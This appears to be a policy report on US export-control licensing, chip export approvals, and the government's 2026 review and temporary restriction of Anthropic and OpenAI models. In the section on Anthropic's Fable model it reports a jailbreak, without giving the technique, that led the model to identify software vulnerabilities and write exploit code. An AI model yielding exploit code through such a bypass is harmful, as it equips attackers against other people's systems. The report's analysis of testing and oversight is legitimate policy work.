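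| Policy of denial | The exporter, who must fit a narrow exception | Most licensed exports to Russia since 2022 |

If BIS does not respond, the result is the same under all four policies, because the goods stay in the country until it issues a license. The policies differ only in the burden of persuasion. None of them sets a standard of proof, so a presumption of denial can be nearly absolute for one buyer and easy to overcome for another.

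### How an application moves through the government

Suppose an American company wants to sell an industrial laser to a Chinese factory. Under its *Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies and departments*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) examines the laser and its intended use, the reliability of everyone involved, and any available intelligence. It normally has nine days to decide the case, return the application, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

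Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If one does not answer in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. An exporter, however, can never treat the government's silence as approval.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee. Commerce appoints its chair, who considers the departments' recommendations but does not have to follow the majority. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* explains that the applicant can present information in person and that a department has five days to appeal the chair's decision. Appeals go first to a committee of assistant secretaries, who decide by majority vote, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President. The Defense Department can delay a sale it considers dangerous but cannot veto it if the other departments support it.

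A license application must be "resolved or referred to the President" within 90 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications*. Time that BIS spends waiting for the applicant's answers or checking on the buyer abroad does not count toward the limit. An application that exceeds the limit is not approved automatically.

Before refusing a license, BIS must give the exporter its reasons and 20 days to reply. The exporter can then appeal within the Commerce Department but rarely to a court, because Congress exempted export licensing from the ordinary law on court review. Critics of a license have no easy way to sue either. Farm and environmental groups persuaded courts to overturn EPA's approvals of dicamba, but a similar challenge to an export license would have little chance. The law also keeps applications confidential, so outsiders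 usually learn how BIS applies a presumption only when Congress publishes the records.

### Huawei, SMIC and the missing applications

BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in December 2020. In October 2021, a House committee released figures on licenses to supply the two companies, covering November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021. BIS approved 113 of 169 applications involving Huawei, or 67%, according to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. Freifeld and Alper report in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* that those licenses were worth $61 billion. SMIC's suppliers received another 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion, and BIS approved more than 90% of their applications.

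The presumption of denial did not cover all these applications, so BIS could have applied it strictly and still approved almost all of them. From August 2020, BIS reviewed some sales to Huawei case by case if the goods supported only networks older than 5G. For SMIC, the presumption applied only to items "uniquely" required for making the most advanced chips (10 nanometers and below). Few items met that description because most chipmaking machines can also make older chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) criticizes this wording because it risked producing few restrictions, if any.

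Approval rates are a poor measure of strictness because companies seldom file applications they expect to lose. Foley Hoag cautioned that Huawei's suppliers had presumably applied for items they were confident posed no security problem. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on AI chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it predicted 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply if it does not presume denial.

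Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies have 1,000 sales in mind. BIS would approve 90% of the 200 harmless ones under any policy. The other 800 are sensitive, and their chances depend on the policy:

| | Chance for a sensitive sale | Sensitive applications filed | All applications | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy, everyone applies | 5% | 800 | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |
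| Strict policy, most hopeless cases stay home | 5% | 20 | 220 | 181 | 82% |
| Looser policy | 25% | 400 | 600 | 280 | 47% |

From the second row to the third, BIS loosens its policy and 99 more sales go ahead, but the approval rate falls from 82% to 47%.

Denial rates can understate how often BIS blocks exports. BIS denied fewer than 1% of the SMIC applications, but it can also return an application without deciding it, which prevents the export just as a denial does. The same limitation applies to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*, which criticizes the agency for denying only 8% of applications in a later set of data.

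BIS objected that the Huawei and SMIC figures captured "an arbitrary snapshot in time", as Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021) reports. The dollar totals are harder to dismiss than the percentages, but a license only permits a sale, and the exporter may never ship all the goods it covers.

### The missile regime and large drones

One of the strictest presumptions in export control applies to missiles. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement that seven governments made in 1987. It now has 35 members, and each makes its own licensing decisions. The regime's guidelines call for a "strong presumption to deny" exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Under the guidelines, approvals should be rare, and the exporting government has to take responsibility for ensuring that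 the buyer uses the system as promised. Less capable systems get case-by-case review.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines group drones with cruise missiles, although a drone like the American Reaper takes off from a runway and comes back. The United States sold Reapers to a few close allies, including Britain and Italy, but turned down several Middle Eastern governments. Some of those governments bought armed drones from China, which is not a member of the regime.

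This weakened the case for refusing, because the harm H in the earlier threshold, B / (B + H), should include only what a refusal would prevent. A refusal prevents little if the buyer can get a similar drone elsewhere. BIS uses this reasoning for some chip-related exports, which it reviews case by case if a foreign product outside American control performs the same function. But the foreign product may be worse, and each exception makes it harder to ask other governments for restraint.

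American officials tried to persuade the other members to relax the guidelines for slower drones, but any change needs consensus. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would act alone and treat large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometers an hour as if they belonged to the less capable group. The Reaper flies at less than 500. In September 2025 the State Department began to review large drones much as it reviews crewed military aircraft. BIS has also lifted some restrictions on drone exports, according to JD Supra's *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs* (2026).

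The strong presumption is still in the guidelines, but the United States got around it by reclassifying the drones, which is a clear example of erosion.

### The H20 and a share of the revenue

BIS began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. It required a license for the most powerful chips and presumed that it would deny applications. Because the rule used a performance threshold, Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed slower versions that fell just below it. BIS tightened the rule a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which needed no license.

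On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its H20 chip. The government published no new rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a license requirement on a single company by notifying it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for chips and materials it could no longer use.

In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. The chip had not changed, and the government had published no new evidence that it was less dangerous. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips.

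The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for license applications. It also gave the government a reason to approve licenses that was unrelated to security. A drug company pays the FDA for a review whatever the result, but under this deal the government earned money only if it approved the license. It earned very little. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

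### Case-by-case review for the H200

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 scores almost seven times as high as the H20 on BIS's measure of processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H20 scores 296 × 8 = 2,368, and the H200 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

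In January 2026 BIS moved chips scoring below 21,000, subject to a limit on memory speed, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter has to certify several things, including that:

- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be at most half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorized remote users;
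- an independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance before they leave.

Without the certification, an application faces the presumption of denial again. The rule therefore lowered the burden of persuasion and raised the burden of production. But much of the new evidence concerns the supply of chips to Americans, or whether a chip is as slow as the exporter claims. Only the buyer can provide most of the evidence about who will use the chips and for what. An exporter can also qualify by committing to submit the certificate before shipment, so BIS may approve an application before it has all the evidence.

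The testing requirement also triggers a 25% tariff. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing, and the government charges the tariff when they arrive, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This argument is reasonable, since Chinese companies that depend on Nvidia have less reason to buy from its Chinese competitors, but the sales also give those companies more computing power in the meantime. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who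 said Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

### What the records show

The House published the license records in November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control statute. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about 26%.

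Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst, took the low approval rate as a sign that BIS was not approving applications "willy nilly". That is a reasonable reading, but a low rate would also be expected after BIS encouraged more ambitious applications. The buyers' identities are more informative. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. However, the Department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

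In every application, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion (the chips ending up with someone other than the stated buyer) as "low". Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman described as suspected smuggling fronts. *The New York Times* had reported that their offices were empty. An exporter that wants the sale is an unreliable judge of this risk, and BIS gains little from putting the burden of production on exporters if it does not check what they submit. BIS replied that several agencies take part in its decisions, and Nvidia said the licenses carried strict conditions.

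Chinese policy may have kept more of these chips out of China than American policy did. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, but Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, without explaining why. The records therefore show how far BIS loosened its policy, but not how much computing power China gained as a result.

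### Diverted chips

A presumption of denial affects only exporters who apply for a license. Nvidia could sell advanced chips to many customers in Singapore or Malaysia without one. Those customers could then illegally send the chips on to China, or legally rent them to Chinese companies over the internet. BIS issued an interim rule against such leasing on November 16, 2026, and said that the Treasury Department and the White House National Security Council had written it.

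Once chips have left the country, the government has to find out where they went and prove that someone broke the law. Commerce investigators spent months examining Megaspeed, a Singaporean company they suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China, until the work suddenly stopped in late 2025. *The New York Times* reported that the halt followed an intervention by Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are now examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials affected the case.

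*Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips had nearly stopped in 2025. According to CBS, interference from Lutnick and others frustrated investigators so much that they began passing cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. These are accusations from insiders, and Lutnick has yet to answer them before the Senate Banking Committee. The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

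Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the same committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that to his knowledge Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it suspected of passing them on to China. Even if that is true, Nvidia could still be liable, because the export rules can treat deliberately avoiding finding something out as knowing it. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that fifteen security and AI policy experts have asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia did this. Prosecutors would have to prove that it did, whereas a license requirement for sales to Singapore would have made Nvidia answer questions about Megaspeed before shipping anything.

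### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on the spread of AI that would have required a license to export advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. The rule also extended export controls to AI models for the first time, by covering the weights of the most powerful ones. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

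The control applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company could send the weights to trusted organizations in allied countries under an exception, but BIS would presume denial for most other exports. Developers could still sell access to a model running on their own computers, because their customers would not receive the weights.

The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, because BIS regulations generally do not cover published information. A developer could therefore have posted weights on the internet for everyone without a license, even though it would have needed one to send them to a single company in India. BIS also exempted unpublished models that were less powerful than the best published one, because controlling them would have achieved little. The default for every developer thus depended partly on what other developers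 chose to publish.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, arguing that the rule would burden companies and offend friendly countries. Developers could again send model weights to most of the world without a license. The government next used export controls on models in June 2026, when it applied them to Anthropic's.

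## The US government's review of new AI models in 2026

No federal law requires a license to release an AI model, and on June 2, 2026 President Trump signed an order that made the government's review of new models voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to take two models off the market. Its main rival, OpenAI, then delayed the public release of its next model by about two weeks because the government asked it to.

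### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and offered it only to a select group of users. The administration began planning a review of such models. Some officials publicly compared the review to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press.

The plan that reached Trump was much weaker. A draft order in May made the review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing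 AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed allowed the government 30 days.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The order sets no standard that models must pass and gives the government no power to approve or refuse them. After the 30 days, the developer can share the model with those partners even if the test results alarm officials. The FDA had more power over drugs in 1938, when it could reject an application within 60 days.

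The order also includes a disclaimer that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, and another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The order therefore restricted nobody, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting a model under a different law.

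### Three days on the market

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

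The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower way around the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

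At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick required an individual license before Anthropic could send either model to any other country or make it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut them off for everyone.

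Press reports differ on whether Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave a reason for the restrictions. Reuters reported that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). Both reports can be true if he named the danger that the law required him to name but not the facts behind it. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

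Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the restriction prevented very little harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. But one successful bypass makes it more likely that someone will find a worse one, and Fable had the same underlying model as Mythos behind its safeguards. Anthropic thought that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

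The dispute was therefore largely about the standard of proof. No developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak, so Anthropic argued that a rule of withdrawing any model with a narrow one would "halt all new model deployments". The government had published no rule on how serious a jailbreak must be. The nearest thing to one came from Anthropic, which later proposed scoring a jailbreak by four things:

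- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works for;
- how much effort an attack would still need;
- how easily others could obtain the technique.

These criteria are sensible, but the company drafted them after a dispute that they would have helped it win. By the company's own account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion.

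An agency that revokes a license ordinarily has to justify doing so, but the Commerce Department did not have to prove its case to anyone. Anthropic had to persuade the government to let it restore models it had already released. The requirement applied "until further notice", so the models would have stayed offline if officials had stopped responding.

Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Those departments do review ordinary license applications, so the government needed less internal agreement to impose this control than it usually needs to grant a license. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", but would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

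### Whether using a model is an export

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain a product.

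Both powers apply to exports, and it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. When a customer abroad types a question, the model answers from Anthropic's computers, and the customer never receives the weights. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Lawfare points out that the bill would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

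The government could reply that using a model can amount to taking it. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reply weak. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

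The worldwide scope is harder still to defend. The military intelligence rule concerns certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners. One argument for a broad ban is that Anthropic could not have screened out every Chinese or Russian user, but the letter also barred the company's own foreign employees.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic itself complied with the controls and negotiated. The government withdrew them a week after the suit, which may have removed much of the reason for a court to rule on them. An agency can still use a legally doubtful power effectively if companies would rather settle than wait for a ruling.

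Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead have published a control listing the technical features that worried it, under an existing category for new technologies. Every developer would then have known whether its models were covered.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that this had "yielded significant progress" and let the company restore Mythos to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This makes sense if the government was worried about who used the models, since it could check named organizations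 but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he attributed the decision to his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. By the company's figures, it stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

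According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to proactively look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised publicly to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to shared government priorities, and supply computing power for official tests. The letter does not make clear which of these public promises the government demanded and which Anthropic volunteered. Only the commitment on security risks deals mainly with the risk that supposedly justified the ban.

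The restriction lasted 18 days, less time than other departments get to comment on an ordinary export license application. Bove notes several commercial reasons for Anthropic to settle quickly. It had recently filed for a stock market listing, investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was racing OpenAI to go public. The government's ability to switch off Anthropic's best products was an obvious risk to investors.

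The administration also faced pressure. Sacks warned that restricting American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, and said, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). A bipartisan group of House members had asked why the ban was imposed and whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same (Duncan, 2026).

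No public evidence shows that commercial pressure caused the reversal. The new classifier gives the government a technical reason for it, though a weak one if Anthropic is right that the bypass was nearly harmless. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones, it is hard to see why the models had to come down. But this is Anthropic's summary of the government's tests, and the results themselves would be much better evidence. A negotiated deal explains the timing at least as well as a change in the risk does, based on what is known.

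### OpenAI waits

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 almost ready in late June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit it at first to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the offices asked because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

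OpenAI agreed. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began on June 26 with around 20 organizations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including people defending computer systems.

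CAISI tested the model, although Trump's June order had given it no role, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official added that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

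The official was right about the law. OpenAI could have launched on June 26 without breaking any rule, even if the government had gone silent. But the company waited, so in practice silence would probably have meant further delay, at least for a while. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 any safer.

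What had just happened to Anthropic probably influenced OpenAI's decision to give in, but Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before the shutdown.

### The framework and the accord

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished by August 1, and three days later White House staff discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The government decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

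There is a decent argument for keeping the hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. That argument does not apply to the review procedure, because a company could know how long a review lasts, or what happens if officials object, without learning anything about the tests. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

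Smaller developers have the most to lose from this secrecy. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know the threshold or the list of trusted partners. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders also cannot tell which models since GPT-5.6 the government should have reviewed, unless a company or an official says so.

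The framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download. The difficulty of recalling them would suggest that they need review more than closed models do. Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The exclusion is reasonable only as long as open models remain clearly less capable than the closed ones under review.

In September, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. Deadlines followed on December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027,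 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord could improve the available evidence, because an auditor inside the company may see things that a 30-day government test would miss. But it does not change the default, so a company could still release a model that its auditor had criticized.

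### Licensing in all but name

Judged by what would have happened if the government did nothing, the episodes differ a great deal:

| Episode | If the government did nothing | Who had to convince whom | Published standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Company could release | Nobody | None; threshold classified |
| June 12 controls | Both models stayed offline | Anthropic had to convince Commerce | None |
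| June 26 partial release | Fable stayed offline; Mythos only for listed users | Anthropic had to convince Commerce | None |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Company could release by law, but waited | OpenAI, in practice, had to convince officials | None |
| August framework | Company can release | Not public | None |
| September accord | Company can release | Nobody | Pledges, later with dates, but no passing mark |

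*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing because the president now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

For Anthropic's models in June this is correct, since Lutnick's letter explicitly demanded a license. For OpenAI it depends on whether the company could have refused in practice. The White House says it could, but a week after the GPT-5.6 launch Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that skips the voluntary review. A company that believes him will treat a request for review as a requirement, whatever the order says about licensing.

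The evidence that this is a licensing system is still thin. It comes from two companies in about a month, and a licensing system would need to treat the next developer predictably. The government gained much of the power of a regulator with a veto but avoided the duties that usually come with it. Developers lack most of the protections that applicants for a drug or reactor license have: a published standard, a deadline, written reasons and a realistic appeal. The public also cannot see what the government tested or what it accepted as proof.

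Few of the critics object to the government having the power to restrict models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and review by courts. Anthropic said on the day of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A statute such as the proposed MONITOR Act would at least make the approval requirement explicit.

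### Fear of favoritism

When standards are secret, people easily suspect favoritism, and the suspicion is hard to disprove. In February, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that this history led some people to speculate that the June ban was also aimed at the company.

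OpenAI's experience is evidence against the simplest version of that theory. OpenAI had no such quarrel with the government, yet the government restricted it two weeks later and gave the same kind of reason. The treatment was still unequal, since Anthropic lost products it was already selling, while OpenAI received a request before its launch. OpenAI had involved officials early, but so had Anthropic, which gave the government Fable to test before releasing it.

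Lutnick added to the suspicion in September. Asked whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). That could refer to better safeguards, but it sounds more like a judgment of the company's loyalty than of its models. OpenAI also reportedly proposed giving the government a 5% stake in the company, though Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies". A stake would give the government a financial reason to approve OpenAI's models, just as its share of Nvidia's and AMD's chip revenue gave it a reason to approve their export licenses.

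The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of how early access could be abused. An administration could secretly make its own party a "trusted partner" before an election and exclude the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. Just Security suggested in June that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by publishing what threat it saw, what a company had to do about it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. In August, however, the White House kept the framework private.

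## American AI laws and bills and who must prove what

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither state makes them show that a model is safe before they release it. Both legislatures had earlier passed stricter bills. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules ranging from mandatory testing with no passing mark to full licensing, but none has become law.

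### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or cyberattacks costing at least $500 million, from future models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No version required a developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model, so the developer could release it if the state did nothing. The drafts differed in how sure the developer had to be that its model was safe.

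The first draft exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. By the summer, Wiener had replaced this exemption with a requirement that every covered developer write a safety protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The NRC applies the same standard to reactors, but it has detailed regulations that give the words a meaning, which California lacked.

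In July 2024, Anthropic asked the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe instead of policing their safety plans in advance. It also proposed that the quality of a company's plan should help show whether the company took "reasonable care". Wiener accepted several of these requests in August and credited Anthropic and others in the industry. The new wording required the developer "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model with an unreasonable risk. Wiener also limited most fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

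Replacing assurance with care shifted the test from the model's safety to the developer's conduct. In the earlier example, a product's chance of serious harm lies somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, and anything above 1% is too much. No honest developer could give assurance that such a model was safe enough, but one that had run the best available tests and matched its rivals' safeguards could argue that it had taken reasonable care. The change therefore made it easier to release a model on inconclusive evidence. It was less drastic than it sounds, because both versions also banned the release of a model if an unreasonable risk remained. To enforce that ban, though, the attorney general would have had to prove the risk in court.

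Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

### New York drops a ban

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the following year's state bills shifted toward transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act at first fit this pattern only in part. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required safety plans and incident reports, but it also barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

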